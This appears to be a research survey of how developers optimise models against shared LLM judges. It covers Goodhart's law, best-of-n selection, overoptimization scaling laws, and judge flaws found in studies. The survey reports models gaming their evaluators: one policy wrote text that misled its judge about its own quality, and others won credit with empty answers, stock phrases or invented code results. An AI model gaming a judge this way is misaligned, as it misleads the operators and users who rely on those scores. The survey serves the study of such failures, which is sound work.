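# Shared LLM Judges Under Competition: What Happens When Many Developers Optimize Against One Evaluator Model

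## Judges, routers and the developers who compete under them

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores the answers of other models. Testers use judges because most chatbot requests have no answer key. A program can check a multiple-choice answer but can't assess the quality of a cover letter, and human graders are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of the practice. It reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human preferences in over 80% of comparisons, about as often as people agreed with one another.

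Since then, the use of judge scores has spread beyond papers. The operator who runs a judge uses its scores to set public rankings or to help decide which model receives a user's query. A developer builds a model and gains when the judge scores it higher. Developers can sometimes raise the score without making their answers more useful, and when traffic depends on the score, many developers have a reason to try.

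### What a judge does

Suppose a user asks how long a train trip takes if the train leaves at 14:50 and arrives at 17:15. Answer A is only "2 hours 25 minutes." Answer B has a greeting, the subtraction in numbered steps with an error in one of them, a final answer of 2 hours 35 minutes, and a tip about reaching the station early. A judge can grade these answers in four ways.

In single-score grading, the judge reads one answer at a time and returns a number. A prompt template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the judge write out its reasoning, then rate the answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. A might get a 7 and B an 8 if the judge credits the visible working and misses the slip. The format needs only one call per answer. But Zheng and colleagues warn that it can miss small differences between answers, and that absolute scores are likely to shift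 when the operator changes the judge model.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. This picks up finer differences but requires more judgments, since ten models make 45 pairs per question and a hundred make 4,950. Many judges also favor the answer in a particular position, so Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and counted a win only when the same answer won both times.

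A rubric replaces the judge's overall impression with a list of pass-or-fail criteria. For the train question, these could be "gives the correct duration" and "states it in hours and minutes". B passes the second criterion and should fail the first, but the judge still has to detect the error. If the operator also supplies a reference answer, the judge only has to check whether each answer matches "2 hours 25 minutes", and B is much less likely to pass. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade math answers, it accepted an incorrect one in 14 of 20 trials under the default prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference solution. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems when asked separately, but the wrong answers it was grading misled it. Reference answers can't help with tasks that have no single correct answer, such as writing a cover letter.

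Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, uses rubrics, pairwise comparisons and reference answers in its Intelligence Index. In version 5.0.1, a model checks answers to 1,000 difficult questions against reference answers. Judges also grade work on long PDF documents against 1,275 criteria and compare business deliverables in pairs for analysis and presentation. Several other parts of the index use test suites and need no judge. The firm uses three judges for the pairwise comparisons, made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to reduce bias toward any one model family. All three companies also compete on the index.

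### How scores become traffic

A router is software that sends each query to one of several models. Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, sort routers by when they choose the model. A pre-generation router chooses before any model has answered, so it has to predict from the query which model would do well, usually by learning from past results. RouteLLM, for example, estimates the chance that a strong, expensive model would beat a weaker, cheaper one on the query. Its developers trained it on human votes and comparisons labeled by an LLM judge, and adding the judge's labels improved it substantially. Moslem and Kelleher also describe two routers, Hybrid-LLM and Arch-Router, that learned from model-generated preferences alone.

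With this kind of router, the judge may never see the answer that the user gets. It influences routing through the training labels. If those labels favored long, worked answers to arithmetic questions, the router will send the train question to B's model before either model has answered.

A post-generation router decides where to send a query after seeing at least one model's answer. In the simplest version, every candidate model answers, the judge scores the answers, and the user receives the top one. Running every model multiplies the cost of each query, so many systems use a cascade, in which a cheap model answers first and the query moves to a more capable model only if the score falls below a threshold. With the threshold at 7.5 and the scores above, a cascade would accept the wrong answer from B's model but reject the correct one from A's model and send the query on.

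Leaderboards direct traffic more loosely, by publishing a ranking that people and companies choose from. The best known is Arena, which began as Chatbot Arena and was for a time called LMArena. A user types any prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the user votes for one before learning which models they were (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). The evaluators on Arena are therefore people. By June 2026 Arena counted more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

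Arena also uses its leaderboard votes to route prompts. *Introducing Max* presents a router, built on more than 5 million of the votes, that sends each prompt to the model it predicts will handle it best. Arena entered a version of Max in its own anonymous battles under a code name, and it took first place overall. Arena then made a faster version the default in its direct chat, so votes cast to compare two models now help decide which model answers other people's queries.

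To get a ranking out of pairwise votes, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical tool for tournaments. It gives each model m a coefficient ξₘ and sets the probability that m beats a rival m′ at

P(m beats m′) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξₘ′ − ξₘ)).

The fitting procedure finds the coefficients that make the recorded wins and losses most probable. If one model has a coefficient of 1.2 and its rival has 0.7, the stronger model should win 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)), or about 62%, of their matchups. For display, Arena multiplies the coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000, which only makes them look like chess ratings.

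In this formula, win probabilities depend only on the differences between coefficients, so if every model's coefficient rises by 0.5, no win probability changes. The coefficients are estimated only from wins and losses. If the weaker developer learns to format answers in a way that voters or judges like, and this raises its coefficient by 0.5, each of the two models has a 50% chance of winning, just as it would if the weaker developer's answers had become more accurate.

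### The Expert Orchestration proposal

*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most ambitious plan for combining judges and routers, which it calls Expert Orchestration. Several of the researchers work at Martian, which builds model routers. The paper argues against relying on a few very large general models. Instead, independent judges would assess the thousands of specialized models already on public platforms, with separate judges for qualities such as factual accuracy, legality and bias. Routers would use these assessments to send each query, or each part of a query, to the most suitable model.

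Their technical case cites routers that scored higher than any single model in the pool at a given cost, and invokes Condorcet's jury theorem to support using many judges. Their economic argument matters more here. Today, they say, a user who wants the best model for each task has to manage several subscriptions and remember which model is good at what. Most people settle for one general model, and its maker can keep them by being good enough at everything. A router behind a single interface removes the effort of switching. A small team with the best model for tax law would then receive the tax questions without first having to build a general assistant, and companies would have to "continuously earn their position through specialized excellence." Router operators would also have a commercial reason to keep their evaluations accurate, because good routing depends on accurate evaluations.

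The argument holds only to the extent that the tax judge's scores track competence in tax law. If a team can win the tax questions more easily by learning what the judge overrates, the same market will reward that instead. Quirke and colleagues don't discuss developers who optimize against the judges. Their open problems are how to evaluate traits such as bias and fairness, combine several judges, build judges, route efficiently, and treat new models with little track record. Their section on alternative views covers market concentration, corporate structure, latency and cost, uses beyond text, and the objection that general models are good enough. The nearest item is a call to study "broader ecosystem dynamics" and their effects on competition and innovation. They also come close in two places, where they note that one type of cascade depends heavily on the quality of its judge and where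 they expect operators to counter the spread of benchmarks that have leaked into training data. In both, they treat the judge's accuracy as something the operator can secure, and leave out what developers might do to it.

In a follow-up from a hackathon project on combining judges, Faustino notes that a model could learn a trick that earns a high score from a single judge even when its answer is wrong. He proposes using several judges, but did not test whether a model trained against the combination would learn to trick that too.

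### The parts of a score

Faustino defines a judge as a function that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one or more numbers. For a judge that returns one number, it helps to split that number into three parts:

J = q + b + noise.

Here J is the score. True quality, q, is what the operator wants the score to measure, such as correctness or usefulness to the user. Judge bias, b, is the part of the score that depends systematically on anything else, and noise is the remaining chance variation, for example between two runs of the same judge on the same answer. Suppose that on a ten-point scale A's short, correct answer about the train deserves an 8 and B's long, wrong one a 3. If the judge adds nothing to A's score but adds 5 points to B's for length and tidy steps, both answers score 8 on average, and which model gets the query depends on noise.

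The equation assumes very little, since b may differ from answer to answer and any gap between a judge's average score and true quality counts as bias by definition. It separates the ways a developer can gain. A developer can raise q by improving its answers, or raise b by training toward whatever the judge overrates. It cannot train noise, but it can submit many entries and benefit from the luckiest. The operator sees only J, so to tell the parts apart it needs a more trusted measurement, such as expert graders or a rule-based checker, for at least some of the answers.

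### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once somebody tries to use it for control. People now apply Goodhart's law to almost any measure used as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four separate mechanisms that the name covers.

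Regressional Goodhart occurs even without bias or bad intent, because selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. An operator who sends all queries to the top scorer among fifty models will, on average, pick a model whose score was raised by luck as well as quality. If quality and noise follow bell curves of equal width, a model that scores 10 points above average is on average only 5 points better. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to beat, because an operator who knows the size of the noise can discount for it. Discounting corrects the estimate but does not remove the noise, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider the effect unavoidable for any inexact measure.

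Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those on which the measure was validated. A judge that tracked quality well on answers of ordinary length may give top marks to answers ten times as long, because nobody checked it on such answers. This is harder to anticipate, since all the earlier evidence supports trusting the judge.

Causal Goodhart happens when someone acts on the measure, or on something linked to it, and breaks the measure's link to the goal. If informative answers tend to be long, and an operator therefore tells every model to write long answers, the scores rise but the answers become no more informative. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) also uses answer length as its example.

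Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. For example, a developer who wants traffic finds that the judge overrates confident phrasing and trains its model to sound certain. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that such a party can work through any of the other three mechanisms, so this variant differs from them mainly in who applies the pressure. In the case they call the cobra effect, an authority attaches a reward to its measure, and the other party's goal becomes its old goal plus the measure. The name comes from a story, possibly a legend, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. An operator who rewards J with traffic changes every developer's goal in the same way.

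### From one developer to many

A laboratory that trains a model against its own judge already faces most of these problems. Four things change when many developers share one judge.

A shared judge has more people searching for its flaws. If each of forty developers independently had a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one of them found it would be 87%. Real developers share methods and staff, so their searches are hardly independent, but at least one of them can still be likely to find a flaw that any single team would probably miss.

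Exploitation of a flaw in the judge also spreads once one developer has found it. Anyone can imitate the style of a high-ranking model's answers or train on them without knowing why the judge scores them so well.

Rewards also depend on rank. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) formally models a developer's payoff as its average chance of beating each rival, minus the cost of its investment. A developer that raises only q can therefore improve its model and still lose traffic to rivals that raise b faster, which cannot happen in a laboratory with only one model.

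Finally, the operator does not control training. A laboratory that catches its model exploiting the judge can stop the run, change the reward and start again from an earlier version. An operator sees only finished models. It can change the judge, the entry rules or how it uses the scores, and developers then adapt.

No study has yet followed a full market in which many developers train against one judge that routes real queries. The available evidence comes from neighboring settings. In training experiments, researchers optimize a model against a judge and compare the score with a more trusted measure. These experiments show most clearly how optimizing against a judge affects a model, but they usually involve only one developer. On Arena, real developers compete for real stakes, but the voters are people, so it is better evidence of how developers behave under a shared evaluator than of the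 particular weaknesses of LLM judges. In some other markets, a language model chooses among sellers, but the sellers compete mostly through their offers and descriptions and do not train models.

The remaining evidence is formal and depends on what developers can do in each model. Raman and colleagues combine theory with data from Arena and from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. They found that developers improved most in the categories where they lagged behind rivals, yet kept their own strengths. This is evidence against the fear that a shared evaluator must make all models alike. In their theory, however, a developer wins only by being more capable. The theory has no counterpart to b, so it cannot show what happens when bias is easier to raise than capability.

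## What happens to true quality when one developer optimizes against a judge

A developer can use best-of-n sampling to optimize against a judge without training anything. Its model writes n answers to each query, a copy of the judge scores them, and the developer sends only the highest-scoring one. This is the simplest setting in which to see how optimization affects true quality q and judge bias b.

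### Picking the best of sixteen

Suppose that across a model's answers to one query, q and b are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Without noise, the score J = q + b has variance 2 and standard deviation √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning answer should score about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5.

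On average, the winner's score of 2.5 is half quality and half bias, because a high score is equally good evidence of q and of b. The same split occurs in regressional Goodhart when noise varies as much as quality. The winner is therefore 1.25 points better than the model's typical answer, whereas a developer who could select on q directly would have gained 1.77 points. In general, quality's share of the score is Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(b)). If b had a standard deviation of 2, the winner would score almost 4, but only a fifth of that, about 0.8, would be quality.

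The developer in this example overestimates its progress by a factor of two, but the progress is real. With 1,000 answers instead of 16, the top score rises to 4.6 and quality to 2.3. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* points out that if selection for independent, well-behaved errors were the only effect, quality could never fall while the score rose. In experiments it does fall, so real judge errors must differ from the ones in this example.

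### Rare answers with a large bias

When b follows a bell curve, an extreme b is as rare as an extreme q. This changes if b has a heavy tail, meaning that very large values are uncommon but not negligible. If the chance that b exceeds x is 1/x² for any x above 1, then among 10,000 answers the largest b is typically around 100, with the runner-up tens of points behind, while the best q is just under 4. The judge therefore picks the answer with the largest b almost regardless of its quality. Because q and b are independent, that answer is on average hardly better than the model's typical one, despite its enormous score.

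By contrast, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that expected true value grows without limit as the score rises if the error is independent of true value, the error's tail is thin enough, and true value has no upper limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that with power-law errors like the one above, the score and the goal can even become negatively correlated, so that further selection does harm.

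A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how this can happen with only three possible answers. A model gives a good answer (quality 0.9) and a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time each, and a bad one (0.4) the remaining 2%. The judge scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, because it overrates a feature that is strongest in the bad answer. On the model's usual output the judge looks reliable, since it ranks the good answer above the mediocre one. Best-of-n sampling then has these effects:

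| Answers drawn per query | Average judge score of the winner | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The judge's score rises as the number of draws increases. With four draws, the judge mostly rejects the mediocre answer, but with a hundred, the bad answer appears in 87% of batches and the judge picks it whenever it appears.

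Training can take this further than sampling. Best-of-n can only choose among answers the model already gives occasionally, whereas training can turn the 2% answer into the usual one. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that for a broad class of reward tails, though not for power laws, best-of-n avoids the severe failures that can occur in training, even when training penalizes drift from the starting model.

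### The scaling laws of 2022 and their successors

Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured the rise and fall systematically in their 2022 scaling-law paper. They used a narrow kind of judge called a reward model, which is a language model trained to output a single number predicting which answer people will prefer. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each small reward model and scored the results with the large one.

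To measure the amount of optimization, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which tells how far the optimized model has moved from the starting model. It is the logarithm of how many times likelier the optimized model is to give an answer than the starting model was, averaged over the optimized model's answers. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain R in the large model's score follows

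R = d(α − β d) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where reinforcement learning means training that makes high-scoring answers more likely. The constant α sets how fast early optimization pays off, and β how quickly further optimization erodes the gain. Both depend on the judge and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve at d = e^(α/β − 1). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n would do best at about 1,400 answers per query, for a gain of 1.25, and drawing more would lower quality.

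Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from runs with up to 1,000 answers, then used it to correctly predict the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so true quality kept improving for longer. A penalty on KL divergence worked much like stopping early and did not improve the quality attainable at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues attributed the eventual fall in quality, and so most of β, to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization reaches answers unlike any in the reward model's training data.

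Later work mostly extended the formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) showed that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn directly from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The 2022 paper had found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data matters, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supply one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If a judge learned from M comparisons and the developer's model may move up to a KL distance of K from its starting point, the best attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Once K passes about log M, the data cannot support further improvement, and more optimization mostly exploits the judge's errors.

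Their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter reference and up to 300,000 comparisons, fit the predicted dependence on M closely, although for the smallest judges a plain log M fit about as well. If the rule holds, an operator would have to raise the number of comparisons to the fourth power to double the attainable gain, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

### What it means when two curves part

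Experiments of this kind usually plot the judge's average score and the reference score over the course of training. When the judge's score keeps rising and the reference score falls, a lenient judge or a strict reference alone can't explain the divergence.

Suppose the judge adds a constant c to every answer's true quality and the reference adds a constant k. If average quality at training step t is q(t), the judge's curve is q(t) + c and the reference's is q(t) + k, so the curves rise and fall together, even if one is far above the other. This is still true if one evaluator spreads its scores more widely, because multiplying by a positive number can't turn a rise into a fall. The curves can move in opposite directions only if the average bias of at least one evaluator changes as the model's answers change. For example, if the judge favors long answers, its average bias grows as the answers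 get longer, even though its preference stays the same.

The gap between the curves is therefore the difference between the judge's bias and the reference's bias. It doesn't show which evaluator drifted, and any bias they share cancels out. If the two evaluators overrate the same trick, both curves can rise while quality falls.

### Two experiments with rubric judges

Two studies from 2026 measured this gap for LLM judges that grade with rubrics. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used judges with their natural flaws. The policy (the model being trained) was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which learned to answer medical and science questions. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and relatively weak model, in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. The reference was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which credited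 a criterion only when all three judged it met.

Under the weak judge, the judge's score rose steeply while the panel's rose much less and then leveled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers checked the criteria the judge had newly credited, and counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel models rejected it. The share of wrong credits climbed from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. In the medical run, the panel's score peaked around step 250 of 475, while the judge's score was still at or near its highest at the end. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The share of wrong credits climbed similarly in medical runs with larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

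The policy had learned to write answers that came close enough to meeting a criterion for the judge to pass them. When the judge wrongly gave credit, the answer met only part of a multi-part requirement in 36% of cases, left the credited point unstated in 35%, and was on topic but did not make the specific point in 29%. Medical answers also grew to about four times their original length.

The panel's members are also language models, but on a separate set of medical and science answers, they matched expert pass-or-fail labels about as well as human experts usually match one another. Each setup ran only once, so the exact percentages could change with another run.

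Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the problem of an uncertain reference by planting the bias themselves. A Qwen3.5-27B judge graded answers from a Qwen3-4B policy. A second copy of the judge checked each answer for one chosen feature, such as particular words or praise of the answer's own quality, and the score rose by 0.5 if the feature was present. This bonus is large, since the researchers counted any answer with an unbiased score above 0.5 as a success. The reference was the first judge's score without the bonus, so the average gap between the biased score and the reference was exactly 0.5 times the share of answers with the planted feature.

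The researchers tested four biases on two datasets, and the policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. They dated the start of hacking to the step at which both the gap and the feature's frequency among top-scoring answers crossed set thresholds. That step ranged from 68 to 478, and the next section discusses how it differed between biases. Hacking usually spread quickly once it began. In five of the six runs, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps.

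The harm appeared in measures other than the training score. Training with the unbiased judge raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that also relies on an LLM judge, some of the hacked models' scores barely fell. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that this judge also happened to favor the models' new habits.

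The two designs complement each other. Planting a bias fixes its size, but the model that adds the bonus also produces the unbiased score, so comparing the two can't reveal flaws the model already had. The panel study can reveal natural flaws, but only where all three panel models detect them.

### Good agreement, poor choices

Operators usually check a judge by measuring how well its scores agree with trusted ones across a large set of answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that this check can be misleading. In the study, GPT-5 scored four answers from Llama models to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. Across the whole set, the scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept. But when the judge picked the best of the four answers to each prompt, it achieved only 21% of the improvement over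 random selection that perfect selection would have achieved.

Most of the judge's agreement with the reference came from differences between prompts. On some prompts all the answers are good, and on others all are poor. A judge can correlate well with the reference by giving higher scores to answers on the first kind of prompt, but that doesn't help choose among answers to one prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 distinct scores, so 67% of pairs tied.

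The best-of-16 example shows why this lower figure is the one that matters. There, the correlation between J and q was 1/√2, or 0.71, and the developer got 1.25 of a possible 1.77 points, which is also 71%. When J and q follow bell curves, the correlation among answers to the same prompt always equals the share of the possible gain that the developer gets. Landesberg's comparison of five judges roughly follows this rule. GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and captured 69% of the gain, while Llama-3.3-70B had 0.23 and captured 19%.

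Asking the judge to compare answers directly can recover some of the lost signal. On matched pairs, this raised the share captured from 21% to 61%. But it did not help in every setup. In a stricter test that used four answers and accounted for computation, full pairwise comparison did worse than scoring each answer separately.

Landesberg studied one-time choices with a fixed judge, not training. A post-generation router makes such choices when it picks among finished answers. For a leaderboard, which averages over many prompts, overall agreement can be the right thing to check.

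### When a stronger judge narrows the gap

Mahmoud and colleagues give the clearest evidence that a better judge helps. When they used GPT-OSS-120B instead of GPT-4o-mini as the judge, its score stayed close to the panel's. The share of wrong credits stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend, and the policy's HealthBench score was still near its peak at the end of training. The remaining errors were of the same kinds as with GPT-4o-mini, but there were only about a seventh as many.

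The stronger judge applied the rubric more accurately, but the rubric was incomplete. About 90% of its weight rewarded answers for including specified content, and under 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. When given the rubric, the panel models preferred the medical policy trained under the strong judge to the original model on 86% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the original on 78%. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. The stronger judge had roughly halved the loss in overall quality, but no judge can enforce a requirement that its instructions omit. Changes to the rubric, such as hiding some criteria during training, are discussed later with other remedies.

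Using a larger judge does not by itself reliably prevent reward hacking. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate a reference judge, GPT-OSS-120B, and then trained policies against them. Among judges that score without reasoning first, larger ones delayed reward hacking and let policies reach a higher peak score from the reference, but every policy eventually hacked its judge. Judges that reason before scoring did better, at least by the reference's scores. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the reference slightly less often on a fixed test than the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning, but policies trained against the smaller judge kept improving on the reference's scores.

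Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found nearly the reverse in creative writing. Their reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed test pairs, but judges that answered immediately trained the better policy in seven of eight matched setups. Larger judges generally trained better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy. One reasoning judge trained better policies when its accuracy was 79% than later, when it had reached 82%. Picking a judge by its accuracy on fixed test pairs, as most operators would, can therefore mean picking the wrong one for training.

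The two results conflict less than they appear to, because in both studies the winning judge was the one built most like the reference. Liu and colleagues used a reference that reasons, and their successful judges were trained on its written reasoning. When they trained reasoning judges without it, the policies hacked those too. Raychev and colleagues used a reference that answers at once, and the judges that answered at once did better. Part of the winning judge's advantage may therefore come from sharing the reference's preferences, a possibility Raychev and colleagues raise. When they had a different and much larger model compare the best outputs from the two kinds of training, it chose those from training with the judges that answered at once in only 42 of 80 cases. The outputs also became much less varied despite their high reference scores. In one setup, 94% of the top policy's stories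 began with the same line.

The experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how badly a reference can fail. The 2022 scaling-law paper had warned that its formulas might break down once models could actively manipulate a judge. One policy in the experiment had learned to do this. Scores from both the judge and the reference rose throughout training, and the researchers discovered the failure only by reading the policy's answers, which had very high reference scores. The answers did not do what the user had asked and consisted largely of text that misled the judge about their quality. GPT-OSS-120B kept giving them high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target this tactic. The same policy, built on a model with only 8 billion parameters, then won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge, and ranked above several far stronger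 models.

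## Which flaws judges have, and which ones get exploited

A judge makes a false positive when it accepts an answer it should reject. Researchers can measure how often this happens without training a model, by giving the judge a fixed set of bad answers and counting how many it accepts. Such tests have found large flaws in many judges. But a developer gains from a flaw only if its model learns to write the answers that trigger it, and the flaw that looks worst in a fixed test is not always the one a model learns to exploit.

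### Empty answers with high scores

In the best-known test, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, 2024) entered "null models", which return the same text to every request, in three benchmarks judged by a GPT-4 model from 2023. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a constant answer unrelated to the questions reached a win rate of 86.5%, against 57.5% for the best verified real model. Versions adapted to the other two benchmarks scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, about level with the best real model, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The researchers assumed that a cheater could query the judge but could not see the test questions or the judge's parameters.

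Constant answers containing only self-praise won less than 1% of comparisons. The successful constant answer confused the judge about which parts of its input to compare, and an automated search made it more effective. AlpacaEval's length correction, which is meant to stop models from winning with long answers, raised this answer's win rate because it was short. Without the correction, the win rate would have been 76.9%.

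This result is now mainly of historical interest, because the judge is old and no developer could sell a model that ignores every question. But it showed that a judge's ratings can closely match people's on ordinary answers and still give top scores to a kind of worthless text that nobody had checked.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a simpler flaw by accident, described in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. While they were training a model with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, the model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model had stopped solving problems and wrote only stock phrases of the kind that introduce a solution, which the judge marked as correct. The judge was given the right answer every time, so the reference solutions that help judges grade mathematics did not prevent this error.

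The researchers then tried ten nearly empty responses, some of them a single punctuation mark, on five sets of reasoning questions. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted them 80.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%. The average rates were lower for GPT-4o (14.6%), Claude 4 Sonnet (12.4%) and OpenAI's o1 (6.0%), but some individual rates were much higher. On one set of math problems, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted one of the ten responses 58% of the time.

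A larger judge was not reliably safer. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 accepted 12.6% of the empty responses, far fewer than the 72-billion version. But the larger judge agreed better with human graders on ordinary answers, so an operator who compared the two on agreement alone would have picked the more vulnerable one. Asking for written reasoning and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered the larger judge's acceptance rate to 50.9% but raised the smaller one's to 40.4%. Retraining worked much better. When Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 truncated answers, labeled as wrong, to a judge's training data, the judge rejected almost all of the ten responses, none of which had appeared in that data.

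*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 ways of manipulating an answer and covered eight tasks, from translation to mathematics. The strongest method, a combination of several tricks, succeeded in 90% to 100% of translation cases against five open judges that scored one answer at a time. In pairwise comparisons with a good reference answer, it succeeded in 3% to 72% of cases. These ranges are not directly comparable, because any rise in a single score that the text's measured quality did not justify counted as a success, while in a comparison the manipulated answer had to keep the judge from choosing the good one. Even a small unjustified rise can matter to a developer, because it may decide a close ranking.

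Judges were harder to fool on questions of knowledge, where the same method succeeded in 36% to 86% of cases. Li and colleagues suggest that judges of translations and summaries rely more on surface features such as fluency, which are easy to fake. Success also depended heavily on the operator's instructions to the judge. Switching from one widely used prompt to another raised a different method's success rate against the judge Mistral-7B from 38% to 96%. A commercial judging service run by Alibaba resisted the standard methods, but a combination of two techniques got high scores for answers that deserved very low ones. Li and colleagues reported the flaw to Alibaba before publishing.

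### How newer judges fare

Judges released in 2026 make few mistakes on ordinary answers. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), GPT-5.5 made no errors in about 250 judgments with a basic prompt. DeepSeek V4 Pro made one, Claude Sonnet 5 made eight and Gemini 3.7 Flash made 13. Developers can exploit only lenient errors, so the direction of a judge's errors matters more to them than the number. All of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were lenient, but only one of Claude Sonnet 5's eight was.

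Persuasion still works on some of these models. In *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) had 22 models referee a tabletop role-playing game whose rules say when a player must roll dice. The players described their actions in ways that made a roll seem unnecessary. GPT-5 ruled wrongly in 14.3% of cases, its successor GPT-5.4 in 18.2% and GPT-5.5 in 7.2%. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate of these newer models, 3.1%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 3.4%, and the version between them did worse than both. A plausible but irrelevant argument raised GPT-5.4's error rate from 8% to 43%. Refereeing a game is a narrow test and differs from grading, but the results give an operator little reason to assume that the next release will be harder to manipulate.

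A newer judge can also have a single serious flaw. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested 14 kinds of worthless answer on two Qwen models released in 2026. Qwen3.8-27B accepted almost none of them. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also rejected nearly all of them, except for one trivial symbol, which it accepted as the correct answer to 84.7% of 471 math problems. Its average acceptance rate over the 14 kinds is only about 6%, which would look fairly safe in a summary table.

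### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The harm a judge's flaw does in training depends less on how often the judge errs than on whether the model being trained can find the error and reproduce it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reaches this conclusion from a review of 58 studies of judges and other automatic checkers.

Random errors are the milder kind. Suppose a judge accepts 20% of bad answers and rejects 20% of good ones at random. Good answers then earn an average reward of 0.8 and bad ones 0.2. The difference is 0.6 instead of the 1 a perfect judge would give, so the model learns more slowly. But training still favors good answers, and the model can't learn a habit that makes the judge wrongly accept its answers more often. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a math benchmark after training with the rewards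 reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% with correct rewards. Other models tolerate far fewer wrong rewards, and one version of Llama collapsed when the rewards on 30% of questions were wrong.

Systematic errors depend on something in the answer, so a model can learn to cause them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted such errors in an otherwise perfect arithmetic checker. In some runs the checker accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was a polite opening, the model began its answers with it and still mostly reasoned correctly. But once almost every answer earned the full reward, the model had little left to learn from, and its accuracy stalled at 64%, according to Gupta and Joshi, compared with 86% under a correct checker. When the word was the name of a programming language, the model began writing imitation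 code with invented results, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

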